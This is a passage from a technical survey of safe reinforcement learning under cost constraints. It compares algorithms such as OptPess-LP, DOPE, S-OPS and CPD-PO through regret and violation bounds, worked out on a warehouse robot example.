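for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $K$ episodes. (They count visits separately for each step of the episode.) The size of the problem appears inside a logarithm, so a thousand times as many episodes adds only about 7 to $Z$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true environment is then among the plausible models throughout learning, and the safety proofs for this family of algorithms assume that it is.

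### Optimism about cost, and pessimism on its own

Agents usually explore an unknown environment optimistically, by picking the policy that does best in the most favourable plausible model. The agent does well if that model is right and otherwise collects data that correct it. Optimism can be extended to constrained problems by choosing the policy and the model together, requiring only that the policy stays within the budget in the chosen model. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, point out that this policy may exceed the budget in the real environment, because a favourable model can understate the cost.

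Suppose the robot knows that the long route is free of collisions and estimates the collision probability on the short route as 0.5, with error $b$. An optimistic robot plans as if the probability were $0.5 - b$ and takes the short route with probability $0.2/(0.5-b)$, or always if this ratio exceeds 1. A pessimistic robot plans as if it were $0.5 + b$ and takes the short route with probability $0.2/(0.5+b)$.

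| Error $b$ | Short trips needed | Optimistic: share of short trips | Optimistic: true cost | Pessimistic: share of short trips | Pessimistic: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 100% | 0.50 | 20% | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 47 | 67% | 0.33 | 29% | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 185 | 50% | 0.25 | 33% | 6.0 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 | 42% | 0.21 | 38% | 6.3 |

The optimistic robot exceeds its budget of 0.2 in every row. The excess per episode is roughly proportional to $b$, which shrinks like one over the square root of the number of trips, so the total excess over $K$ episodes grows like $\sqrt{K}$. Bura and colleagues list this rate for OptCMDP, an optimistic exploration algorithm from 2020.

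The pessimistic robot is always within budget, and its reward approaches 6.4 as the data accumulate. But the reward approaches 6.4 only because the robot has no use for its budget that looks better than the short route. Suppose there is also a middle route that earns 6.5 and leads to a collision on a quarter of trips, and that the robot knows both numbers exactly. It can use up its budget by taking the middle route 80% of the time and the long route otherwise, which earns 6.0. When $b$ is 0.2, the short route appears to allow only 5.7. The robot therefore never takes the short route again, so $b$ stays at 0.2 and the robot earns 6.0 instead of 6.4 in every later episode.

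Ordinary optimism about reward doesn't help here, because the robot already knows what every route earns. Its uncertainty about the short route's cost stops it from exploring. To offset that, the agent needs a reward bonus that depends on its uncertainty about cost.

### How large the bonus must be

At $b = 0.1$ the robot may take the short route on a third of episodes. For this cautious mixture to look as good as the true optimum of 6.4, the short route needs a bonus $x$ such that

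$$4 + \tfrac{1}{3}(6 + x) = 6.4,$$

which gives $x = 1.2$. For other errors, the same calculation gives $x = 12b$. At $b = 0.2$, for example, the bonus is 2.4, and the short route then looks better than the middle one. The robot takes it on 29% of episodes, which earns 5.7 rather than 6.0 for a while, but every trip reduces the error. Once $b$ is below 0.1, the short route earns more than the middle route even without the bonus.

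The factor of 12 is the price of cost from the Lagrangian method. It comes from a general argument about mixing policies. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the budget $d$, and let $\Delta = d - c_0$ be the safety gap of the baseline, whose cost the agent knows. Suppose that pessimism raises the apparent cost of $\pi^*$ by $e$, so that it may look as expensive as $d + e$. The agent can still follow $\pi^*$ with probability $\gamma$ and the baseline otherwise, as long as $c_0 + \gamma(\Delta + e) \le d$. The largest such probability is

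$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + e}.$$

This mixture loses $(1-\gamma)\,(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_0))$ of reward compared with $\pi^*$, where $\pi_0$ is the baseline. A bonus $B$ on $\pi^*$ makes up the loss if $\gamma B$ is at least as large, which means

$$B \ge e\,\frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_0)}{\Delta}.$$

The fraction equals the upper limit on the price derived earlier. The numerator is unknown to the agent in advance, but it can't exceed $H$ because the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. A bonus of $H/\Delta$ times the uncertainty is therefore always enough, which is why the bonuses in these algorithms grow as the safety gap shrinks.

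### C-UCRL, the forerunner

In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) combined high estimates of reward with high estimates of cost in an algorithm called C-UCRL. They assumed the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards or costs. Their example is a Mars rover that can predict where each command will take it but doesn't know which places are hazardous. The constraints limit the long-run average cost per step.

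C-UCRL adds one confidence width to each estimated reward and cost, caps both at 1, and solves the linear programme with these raised values. Because the transition probabilities are exact, a policy that meets the constraint with the raised costs also meets it with the true costs, as long as the true costs lie within their confidence intervals.

The bonus on reward doesn't scale with the safety gap, so it may not overcome the pessimism. C-UCRL instead gets its data by returning to the baseline. In its $k$-th cycle, it runs the baseline for $h$ steps and the newly calculated policy for $(k-1)h$ steps, so the baseline's share of the cycle is $1/k$. Over $T$ total steps, the baseline runs for a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

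Zheng and Ratliff proved that the regret grows like $T^{3/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every policy meets the constraints. This exponent would be expected if the agent could rely only on data from the baseline, because $\sqrt{T}$ observations leave an error proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, which adds up to $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ steps. The proof also assumes that the linear programme has a solution in every cycle. In practice, Zheng and Ratliff ran the baseline at the start until a solution existed.

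### OptPess-LP step by step

Robots in unfamiliar buildings rarely know their transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues removed that assumption in OptPess-LP, the zero-violation algorithm whose regret bound appeared in the introduction. The agent knows a baseline $\pi_0$ and its expected cost $c_0$, and repeats these steps in every episode:

1. It updates its estimates of the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, and the widths $\beta(s,a)$.
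2. It raises each estimated cost to $\hat c(s,a) + (1 + HS)\,\beta(s,a)$.
3. It calculates the baseline's expected cost in the estimated model with these raised costs. If the result is at least $(d + c_0)/2$, halfway between the baseline's true cost and the budget, it runs the baseline.
4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose raised cost in the estimated model is at most $d$. Among these it runs the one with the highest expected reward after adding a bonus $\alpha\,\beta(s,a)$ to each estimated reward. A linear programme finds this policy.

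The factor $1 + HS$ in step 2 replaces a search for the worst plausible model. The 1 covers the error in the cost, and the $HS$ covers the error in the transitions. Each of the $S$ next-state probabilities may be wrong by $\beta$, and arriving in a wrong state can add at most $H$ to the cost of the rest of the episode. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the raised cost of every policy in the estimated model is at least its true cost, so every policy that passes the test in step 4 is safe, including policies the agent has never run.

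Step 3 is necessary because the raised costs may at first be so high that no policy passes, not even the baseline. The agent still runs the baseline, because outside information already establishes that it is safe. Waiting until the raised cost falls to the halfway point leaves room to mix other policies with the baseline.

The bonus factor in step 4 is

$$\alpha = 1 + HS + \frac{4H(1+HS)}{\Delta}.$$

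The first part, $1 + HS$, is ordinary optimism, which covers errors in the estimated rewards and transitions. The fraction is the bonus from the mixing argument. One factor of 2 comes from the raised cost, which can exceed the true cost by up to twice the added amount, and another is needed because step 3 uses half of the gap. With this bonus, the estimated reward of the agent's chosen policy is always at least the true optimal reward.

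Regret then has two sources. In the baseline phase, the agent loses up to $H$ per episode. Afterwards it loses at most the amount by which it overrates the policy it runs. Running the policy produces data on exactly the actions that the policy uses, so the overrating shrinks. Because the bonus is proportional to $1/\Delta$, so is this part of the regret. The full bound, without logarithms and constants, is

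$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}}{\Delta} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min(\Delta,\Delta^2)}.$$

The second term doesn't depend on the number of episodes, but it can be very large. The formulas are restrictive even for the warehouse fork, which has one state, two actions and one step. With 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the robot has to run the baseline until $2\beta$ falls below 0.1, which takes about 6,270 episodes. These episodes only confirm that the long route is free of collisions, which was already known. When the phase ends, the robot's raised estimate of the cost of the untried short route is 7.9, although a collision has a cost of 1, so it may take that route on only about 1% of episodes. The coin toss from the introduction was equally safe and allowed the robot to take the short route on 20% of episodes from the first day.

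### DOPE and tighter estimates

Bura and colleagues report the same problem in simulations, where OptPess-LP used its baseline for long stretches and its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. Their own algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), also runs the baseline at first and then solves a linear programme, with two changes.

DOPE uses narrower intervals for the transitions than OptPess-LP does. The observed frequency of an event that happens 1% of the time varies far less than that of an event that happens half the time, and Bernstein's inequality, unlike Hoeffding's, accounts for this. The main term in DOPE's interval for a next-state probability $\hat P$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\hat P(1-\hat P)/n}$. Because the probabilities of all the next states add up to 1, the total error DOPE allows for grows like $\sqrt{S/n}$, compared with $S/\sqrt{n}$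 for OptPess-LP. With 100 states, DOPE's allowance is ten times smaller.

DOPE also lets the agent choose any plausible transition model along with its policy. Bura and colleagues argue that a bonus on reward alone encourages too little exploration to make up for the pessimism about cost. Choosing a favourable model is safe here, though it was not under plain optimism, because the agent raises the costs enough to cover the difference between the chosen model and the true one. A policy that stays within the budget in the chosen model with raised costs therefore also stays within it in reality.

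They compared the algorithms on small problems, averaging over 20 runs. In one, a device plays streamed media and can request a fast or a slow service. The agent tries to keep the buffer from running empty, with a budget of five expected uses of the fast service in ten steps. The baseline used one fifth of the budget. OptCMDP had the lowest regret but clearly exceeded the budget, while DOPE and OptPess-LP stayed within it. DOPE's regret began to level off after the baseline phase, while OptPess-LP's was still rising in a straight line. Better baselines lowered DOPE's regret slightly.

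The theory explains the contrast. The buffer has 21 possible levels, so the bound on the baseline phase, ignoring constants and logarithms, is about 46 million episodes for OptPess-LP and about 550,000 for DOPE.

Yu, Lee and colleagues tightened the estimates again in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). To allow for errors in the estimated transition probabilities, DOPE assumes at every step that the rest of the episode could cost as much as $H$, but these worst cases can't all happen. The total cost of an episode lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most of order $H^2$. By the law of total variance, the contributions of the individual steps add up to this variance, whereas a separate worst case for each of the $H$ steps would give $H^3$. The new algorithm, DOPE+, uses this to reduce the main part of the allowance for transition errors by a factor of about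 $\sqrt{H}$.

They also found a minor flaw in DOPE's proof, which requires that the amount added to each cost never increase as data accumulate, so that once the baseline passes the test, it keeps passing. DOPE's amount depends on the estimated transition probabilities and can increase when those estimates change. Using a slightly larger amount that depends only on the visit counts fixes the proof.

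Without constants and logarithms, the guarantees are as follows:

| Algorithm | Episodes on the baseline only | Leading term of the regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $H^4S^3A/\min(\Delta,\Delta^2)$ | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}\,/\,\Delta$ |
| DOPE | $H^4S^2A/\Delta^2$ | $H^3\sqrt{S^2AK}\,/\,\Delta$ |
| DOPE+ | $H^3S^2A/\Delta^2$ | $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}\,/\,\Delta$ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | | $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$ |

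The lower bound comes from unconstrained problems, which are constrained problems where every cost is zero. The regret bound for DOPE+ is larger by a factor of $H\sqrt{S}/\Delta$, which is 20 if the gap $\Delta$ is $H/2$ and there are 100 states. When $\Delta$ is proportional to $H$, the DOPE+ bound depends optimally on the episode length $H$, and only the factor $\sqrt{S}$ remains.

On a test problem with three states and 30 steps per episode, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither algorithm exceeded the budget. This supports the idea behind the tighter estimates, but it can't be a direct test of the theorem. The theorem adds an amount to each cost, and even after 200,000 visits to every action, one term in that amount would still be many times the largest possible real cost. With a term that large, the baseline phase would never have ended, so the experiment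 presumably used smaller constants.

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for very large problems. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends the mixing argument to problems where a limited number of features describes the states and actions. In its simplest case, a one-step problem with $m$ features, the regret bound is $m^{1.5}\sqrt{K}/\Delta + m^2/\Delta^2$ when the noise and the other scale constants equal 1. The agent runs its safe policy only when its data are too uncertain to use any other policy, and the number of times this happens grows logarithmically.

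### How much the safety gap matters

The factor $1/\Delta$ in these bounds arises partly because the agent doesn't know how far its baseline's reward is from the optimum. Suppose the robot's baseline takes the short route 30% of the time, so that it earns 5.8 at an expected cost of 0.15. The gap $\Delta$ falls from 0.2 to 0.05, but the baseline's reward is now only 0.6 below the optimum, so the robot still needs a bonus of $0.6/0.05 = 12$. An algorithm that uses $H$ as the numerator makes the bonus four times as large as before, because $H$ stays the same while $\Delta$ shrinks.

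*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) proves that, for any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{K}$, regret must depend on how far below the budget a policy can go. This gap, $\Delta_{\max}$, is the largest of any policy and can be much larger than the baseline's. For the robot, $\Delta_{\max}$ is 0.2 because the long route has no cost, even if the designers supplied a baseline whose gap is 0.05.

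Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, worked out how both gaps enter. In their setting, costs have a fixed distribution but rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. They start from an earlier algorithm, S-OPS, which has no separate baseline phase. It selects a candidate policy with optimistic estimates of both cost and reward, calculates a pessimistic upper bound $w$ on the candidate's expected cost, and then tosses a weighted coin at the start of the episode. If $w$ exceeds the budget, it runs the baseline with probability

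$$\frac{w - d}{w - c_0}$$

and the candidate otherwise. When the robot's error is 0.1, its optimistic candidate takes the short route half of the time, and $w$ is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. The coin selects the baseline with probability $0.1/0.3$, or one third. Overall the robot takes the short route on a third of episodes, exactly as often as pessimism permits. The optimism determines what the robot tries, and the coin limits how often it tries it.

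Zuo and Stradi proved that the regret of S-OPS is proportional to $1/\Delta$, where the earlier analysis had $1/\Delta^2$ for gaps below 1. Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, begins by looking for a better baseline. It searches for a policy with the largest possible gap, using the original baseline to stay within the budget during the search. After about $1/(\Delta\,\Delta_{\max})$ episodes it has a policy whose gap is at least half of $\Delta_{\max}$, and it uses this as the baseline for S-OPS. Its regret is

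$$\frac{\sqrt{K}}{\Delta_{\max}} + \frac{1}{\Delta\,\Delta_{\max}},$$

leaving out logarithms and the dependence on states, actions and steps. They also proved a matching lower bound, so no safe algorithm can improve on either term in their setting. For the robot with a gap of 0.05, the factor on $\sqrt{K}$ falls from 20 to 5, in return for a fixed loss proportional to 100. The weakness of the original baseline therefore matters only at the beginning. If the agent has time to learn, an engineer who can supply only a barely safe baseline loses much less than the earlier bounds suggested.

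### When the agent knows no safe policy

Sometimes, as with the two unmarked doors, the designers know that a safe policy exists and what its cost is, but they don't know the policy. For this case Liu and colleagues developed OptPess-PrimalDual, which takes its form of pessimism from a method for one-step problems in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (2021). OptPess-PrimalDual adjusts a weight on cost, as dual ascent does, and applies pessimism to the budget instead of to the estimated costs.

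In episode $k$, the agent aims for a reduced budget $d - \epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. It plans with optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint by comparing the policy's estimated cost with the reduced budget. Because the cost estimates are optimistic, the unknown safe policy also looks safe in the agent's model, which keeps the multiplier from growing too fast. Planning requires only backward induction, which takes less computation than the linear programme in OptPess-LP.

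The reductions $\epsilon_k$ offset errors in the cost estimates. Over $K$ episodes, optimistic estimates understate the true costs by a total of up to about $8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, and the reductions add up to about $10H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, with the same logarithmic factor omitted from both. The reductions are large enough to cover both the understatement and the growth of the Lagrange multiplier, so the total violation stays below a limit that doesn't depend on $K$. The regret has the same leading term as that of OptPess-LP.

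That limit can still be high. The guarantee takes effect only once $\epsilon_k$ is at most half the safety gap, because the reduced budget may be impossible to meet before then. For the warehouse fork, with a gap of 0.2 and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 100,000 episodes. The total also lets later episodes that stay under budget offset earlier ones that exceed it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its early episodes.

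Kalagarla and colleagues replaced the optimistic estimates with posterior sampling. Their algorithm, Safe PSRL, starts from a prior probability distribution over possible transition models and updates it by Bayes's rule after every step. At the start of each episode, it draws one model from the current distribution and plans as if that model were true. The draws vary more for uncertain parts of the environment, so the agent explores those parts without a bonus. As in OptPess-PrimalDual, the algorithm puts a weight on cost and plans with a reduced budget, and the reduction shrinks over time.

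The draws can understate danger. Suppose the robot began by treating every collision probability as equally likely and has had five collisions in ten short trips. About a quarter of its draws will then put the probability below 0.4, and in those episodes it plans for less risk than there is. Safe PSRL limits only the average total violation, where the average is over the prior as well as chance events, so the guarantee depends on how good the prior is. In this average sense, the violation stays bounded and the regret is at most about $H^{2.5}\sqrt{S^2AK}/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is now the budget minus the cost that a safe policy is known to achieve. Safe PSRL matches the rate of DOPE+ without needing a safe baseline.

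Kalagarla and colleagues report that Safe PSRL also performed better in experiments than the optimistic algorithms that need a safe policy. Safe PSRL has an advantage in this comparison because it is allowed to exceed the budget early on, so it can collect informative data sooner.

In posterior sampling, the single sampled model may also have no policy within the budget. Confidence intervals avoid this problem because the true environment is very likely to be among the plausible models, so an optimistic agent that searches all of them will find one in which the budget can be met. Kalagarla and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that every model the prior allows has a policy with cost at most $c_0$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024), which studies agents that run without resets, instead assumes that the true environment has a policy whose cost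 is below the budget by a margin large enough to cover the difference between the true model and a sampled one.

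## What a guarantee of constraint satisfaction promises

The safety theorems for the algorithms described so far differ greatly in strength. OptPess-LP and DOPE stay within the budget in every episode, OptPess-PrimalDual has a limit on its total violation, and the online method of Liu, Li and Yang produces a safe policy at the end but may exceed the budget before then. All of these theorems hold only with high probability and concern the expected cost of an episode, which can differ a good deal from its actual cost.

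### From a safe final policy to zero violation

Let $[x]_+$ stand for $x$ when $x$ is positive and for 0 otherwise. The total violation over $K$ episodes is

$$V_+(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[J_c(\pi_k) - d\big]_+ .$$

There are four main guarantees, each of which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

| Guarantee | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe final policy | $J_c(\hat\pi) \le d$ for the policy $\hat\pi$ returned at the end | Any amount of violation during learning |
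| Slowly growing violation | $V_+(K)/K$ shrinks to zero | Violations that never stop, if they become rarer or smaller |
| Bounded violation | $V_+(K) \le C$ for every $K$ | A fixed total of violation |
| Zero violation | $J_c(\pi_k) \le d$ in every episode | Single episodes that cost more than the budget |

Zero violation implies bounded violation, which implies slowly growing violation. Zero violation also implies a safe final policy, since the last policy the agent ran was within the budget. Slowly growing violation implies only an approximately safe policy. If engineers pick one of the $K$ training policies at random, it exceeds the budget by $V_+(K)/K$ on average.

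The two unmarked doors from the introduction show the difference between bounded and zero violation. If the robot opens each door with probability one half on its first trip, its expected cost is 0.25, which is 0.05 over the budget. After that trip it knows the layout and can stay within the budget, so its total violation remains 0.05 however long it runs.

### How signed sums mislead

Many papers add up the differences first and take the positive part afterwards:

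$$V_{\pm}(K) = \Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big]_+ .$$

An episode under the budget then cancels one over it. Suppose the warehouse robot takes the short route in 400 of 1,000 episodes and the long route in the other 600. Each short trip is 0.3 over the budget and each long trip is 0.2 under it, so the excesses sum to 120 but the signed violation is zero. Regret cancels in the same way, because the robot earns 3.6 more than the best safe policy on each short trip and 2.4 less on each long one. Both signed measures are therefore zero, although every policy the robot ran either exceeded the budget or earned only 4.

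Cancellation also means that a bound on signed violation that doesn't depend on $K$ can be weaker protection than a bound on $V_+$ that grows like $\sqrt{K}$. In the five-episode cycle of dual ascent described earlier, the signed total never rises more than 0.4 above its value at the start of the cycle, so it stays bounded, but the sum of the excesses grows without end, by an average of 0.12 per episode. Liu and colleagues prove bounded signed violation for OptPess-PrimalDual.

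Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, noted that a bound on the positive sum implies one on the signed sum, but not the reverse. Later papers call the positive versions "strong" and the signed versions "weak". A strong bound also limits the number of bad episodes. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that at most about $\sqrt{K}/\epsilon$ episodes can exceed the budget by $\epsilon$ or more. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this means that at most 10,000 of a million episodes, or 1%, can exceed it by 0.1 or more.

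The usual argument against signed sums comes from driving. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a car cannot make up for earlier crashes by being overly safe in later episodes. That is true, but the same objection applies to a budget on expected cost, because the optimal mixture also offsets trips with collisions against trips without them. The robot that alternates between routes and the robot that follows the optimal 40% mixture every time both have 200 collisions in 1,000 episodes on average, yet the first has a total violation of 120 and the second has none.

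There are two better reasons to count only the excesses. Engineers may stop training at any episode and keep the latest policy, which for the alternating robot could be "always short". The people at risk may also differ between episodes, and a passenger who accepts a 20% risk on one trip is not protected by someone else's safer trip. The signed sum is the right measure when episodes can compensate for one another, as when the cost is fuel from a shared tank.

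The two kinds of guarantee can be very close in practice. The algorithm in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) rotates through a small set of policies, and its original violation bound relies on cancellation. A version in the appendix instead draws one of these policies at random, with suitable probabilities, at the start of each episode. With that change alone, the sum of the excesses grows no faster than $H\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. The agent uses each policy about as often as before, but the draw now counts as part of the episode's policy.

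### Bounding the excesses alone

Efroni and colleagues obtained the first strong bound, proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, with an algorithm that solves a large linear programme in every episode. Their primal-dual algorithms needed less computation but had only weak bounds. Müller and colleagues later proved the $K^{0.93}$ bound for a regularised primal-dual method, and Stradi and colleagues reduced the exponent to one half for both regret and violation. Over a million episodes, $K^{0.93}$ is about 380,000 and $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000.

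CPD-PO achieves this by changing how the Lagrange multiplier is set. Dual ascent raises and lowers the multiplier gradually, which causes the swings described earlier. CPD-PO uses only two values. It sets the multiplier to zero if the latest policy appears to be within the budget and to $(H+1)/\Delta_{\max}$ otherwise, where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest gap between the budget and any policy's expected cost.

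For the robot, the high price is 100 in the original units of reward. (After scaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1, it is $2/0.2 = 10$.) The priced reward is then

$$\begin{cases} 4 + 6p & \text{if } p \le 0.4,\\ 4 + 6p - 100\,(0.5p - 0.2) = 24 - 44p & \text{if } p > 0.4. \end{cases}$$

This rises until $p = 0.4$ and falls steeply afterwards, so the 40% mixture is the unique best policy. A penalty that applies only above the budget puts the peak exactly where the budget runs out, which a fixed penalty on every unit of cost could not do.

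A learner that jumped to the best response would still switch between routes each time the price changed. CPD-PO therefore changes its policy gradually, using a method for rewards that vary arbitrarily between episodes. It uses optimistic cost estimates to judge whether a policy is within the budget, so it misses some violations early on, but these errors shrink quickly enough that their sum grows only like $\sqrt{K}$. The violation bound does not depend on $\Delta_{\max}$, though the regret bound does. The designer also has to give the algorithm $\Delta_{\max}$, which is rarely available before learning.

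*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* proves the next stronger guarantee in the table, bounded violation, for an algorithm called CV-OPS that does not need to know a safe policy in advance. CV-OPS first searches for low-cost policies with one learner, while a second learner puts more weight on whichever constraint has the worst cost relative to its budget. The search ends when the total observed costs are far enough below the budgets that luck is an unlikely explanation. The agent then uses a random mixture of all the search policies as the baseline for S-OPS, the coin-tossing algorithm from the previous section, which stays within the budget from then on.

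All of the violation therefore happens during the search. The bound on the search's length doesn't depend on $K$, but it is proportional to $1/\Delta_{\max}^4$. That factor is 625 for the robot, and it would be 160,000 if no policy could get more than 0.05 below the budget. A better learner for the search would reduce the exponent from 4 to 2.

### What zero violation leaves open

The robot that follows the 40% mixture has zero violation but still collides about 200 times in 1,000 episodes. In 95% of runs of this length, the number of collisions would be between roughly 175 and 225. Improving the learning algorithm would not lower this number, because the budget permits these collisions.

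The definition also depends on when the episode's policy is fixed. In the earlier S-OPS example, the coin selects a candidate policy in two episodes out of three. That candidate takes the short route half of the time, and its true expected cost of 0.25 exceeds the budget. Zuo and Stradi count the random choice between policies as a single policy, and the expected cost of every episode, averaged over the coin toss, is within the budget. However, an operator who could see the coin might reasonably call two thirds of the episodes unsafe, because the robot starts them with the candidate policy.

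A zero-violation guarantee also holds only with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the confidence parameter. In the remaining runs, unlucky data mislead the agent, and the theorem does not limit the violation. If the robot took the short route in every episode of such a run, its total violation over 1,000 episodes would be 300. With $\delta = 0.05$, the average total violation across all runs could therefore be as high as 15.

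Such an extreme failure is improbable, because large sampling errors are much rarer than small ones. Suppose the robot's upper limit for the collision probability were 0.45, below the true value of 0.5. The robot would then take the short route on 44% of trips, at an expected cost of 0.22, and those trips would supply data to correct the mistake. But the agent can't detect during a run that its limit is too low.

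Reducing $\delta$ requires relatively little extra data, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. For the warehouse fork with 1,000 episodes, reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the quantity $Z$ in the confidence widths of Liu and colleagues from about 13 to 24, so the robot needs about 80% more data for the same precision. Users should also check whether a theorem's total failure probability is $\delta$ or a multiple of it. The safety theorem for S-OPS holds with probability $1-5\delta$, with one $\delta$ for errors in the costs and four for errors in the transitions, so 95% confidence requires $\delta = 0.01$.

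Reducing $\delta$ protects only against unlucky samples. If the warehouse floor becomes slippery after a month, or the supposedly safe baseline exceeded the budget from the start, the theorem's assumptions are false and its confidence level does not apply.

### What strictness costs

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much more data an agent needs if its final policy may not exceed the budget at all. Their agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They compared two goals, both of which require the final policy to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. Relaxed feasibility lets the policy exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, while strict feasibility allows no excess.

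In a discounted problem, leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of simulator queries are

$$\text{relaxed: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{strict: } \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\Delta_{\max}^2}.$$

The relaxed count is the same as for an unconstrained problem. Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the strict count by more than logarithmic factors, so the strict goal is harder for any method. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible gap is 100. The strict goal takes about four times as many queries as the relaxed one if the gap is 50, a hundred times as many if it is 10, and ten thousand times as many if it is 1.

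The extra factor arises because the agent plans for a slightly smaller budget to be sure of meeting the true one. In an episodic problem, reducing the budget by $x$ lowers the best reward by at most $xH/\Delta_{\max}$, by the same mixing argument that gave the exploration bonus. To keep this loss near $\varepsilon$, the agent can reduce the budget by only about $\varepsilon\Delta_{\max}/H$. The reduction has to cover all the error in the agent's cost estimates, so those estimates must be accurate to within $\varepsilon\Delta_{\max}/H$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of this error, so it increases by a factor of $(H/\Delta_{\max})^2$.

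Liu, Li and Yang use this reduction, which is why their strict count of episodes, given earlier, is $(H/\Delta_{\max})^2$ times their relaxed one. Their agent has no simulator and must learn from complete episodes. It can't learn from fewer samples than an agent with a simulator, because any online algorithm can also run inside a simulator, and one that needed fewer samples would contradict the lower bound of Vaswani and colleagues. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on $1/(\varepsilon^2\Delta_{\max}^2)$ for agents that maximise undiscounted long-run average reward.

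In the robot example, tolerating a small excess cost greatly reduces the number of trips needed. Suppose engineers want a final reward within 0.1 of the best, which is 6.4, with 95% confidence in the collision estimate. If they tolerate an excess cost of 0.1, the robot can plan for a budget of 0.25, and they need to estimate the collision probability only to within 0.083. By Hoeffding's inequality, that takes about 270 short trips. If they tolerate no excess, the robot must plan with the top of the confidence interval, and they need a precision of about 0.011, which takes about 15,600 trips.

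This comparison makes the relaxed goal look better than it should, because an excess of 0.1 is half of the budget. Using one $\varepsilon$ for both quantities simplifies the formulas, but a tolerance that is small for reward may be large for cost. With a cost tolerance of 0.01, the robot would need about 3,500 trips even under relaxed feasibility.

The strict theorem of Liu, Li and Yang certifies a mixture of every policy from training. To use the mixture, an operator picks a training episode at random and follows that episode's policy. Because the agent plans for a reduced budget, later policies have costs far enough below the original budget to offset earlier ones that exceeded it. A signed sum is enough to prove this, and the cancellation is valid because the theorem concerns the mixture's average cost. As with the mixtures described earlier, an operator who draws one policy and keeps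 it permanently may get an unsafe one.

### Limits at every step

A guarantee can cover actual episodes if the constraint applies to them. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, study the per-step limits defined in the introduction. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a next state that would break the limit. Under this rule, the warehouse robot could never take the short route, even if it led to a collision on only one trip in a million.

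Earlier theory for this kind of constraint assumed either that only actions could be unsafe, or that each action led to one predictable state. Shi and colleagues allow random transitions and unsafe states, so an action that is harmless now can lead to a state from which the agent cannot continue safely. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, works backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, it keeps only the actions whose possible next states are all in the set it has already estimated to be safe for the following step. Because this restricts exploration, the algorithm compensates with bonuses for uncertainty about transitions and about the safe sets at earlier and later steps.

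The method requires two kinds of prior knowledge. The agent needs an initial set of safe states and actions that it can use from the first episode. It also has to know which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues explain why the second requirement is unavoidable. If the agent wrongly believes that an action can lead to an unsafe state, it never tries that action, and it loses reward in every episode if the action is part of the best policy. If it overlooks an unsafe state that an action can lead to, it will sometimes enter that state.

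An agent under such a rule can't test dangerous actions, so it has to infer the danger from related experience. Shi and colleagues assume that safety costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of $m$ known features of the state, the action and the next state. Measurements in safe places then help the agent estimate both in places it hasn't tried. The regret is at most about $m^{1.5}H^3\sqrt{K}/\Delta_c$, where $\Delta_c$ is a safety-related parameter, and no algorithm can do better than the larger of $mH\sqrt{K}$ and $H/\Delta_c^2$. The safety guarantee is much stronger than a limit on expected cost, but it depends on the features being right.

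### When rewards change arbitrarily

In the setting of Zuo and Stradi, the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs keep a fixed distribution. In a warehouse, for example, the short route might be valuable one day and worthless the next, depending on the orders, while its collision risk stays at one half. Regret is then the reward lost relative to the best single policy within the budget, chosen in hindsight.

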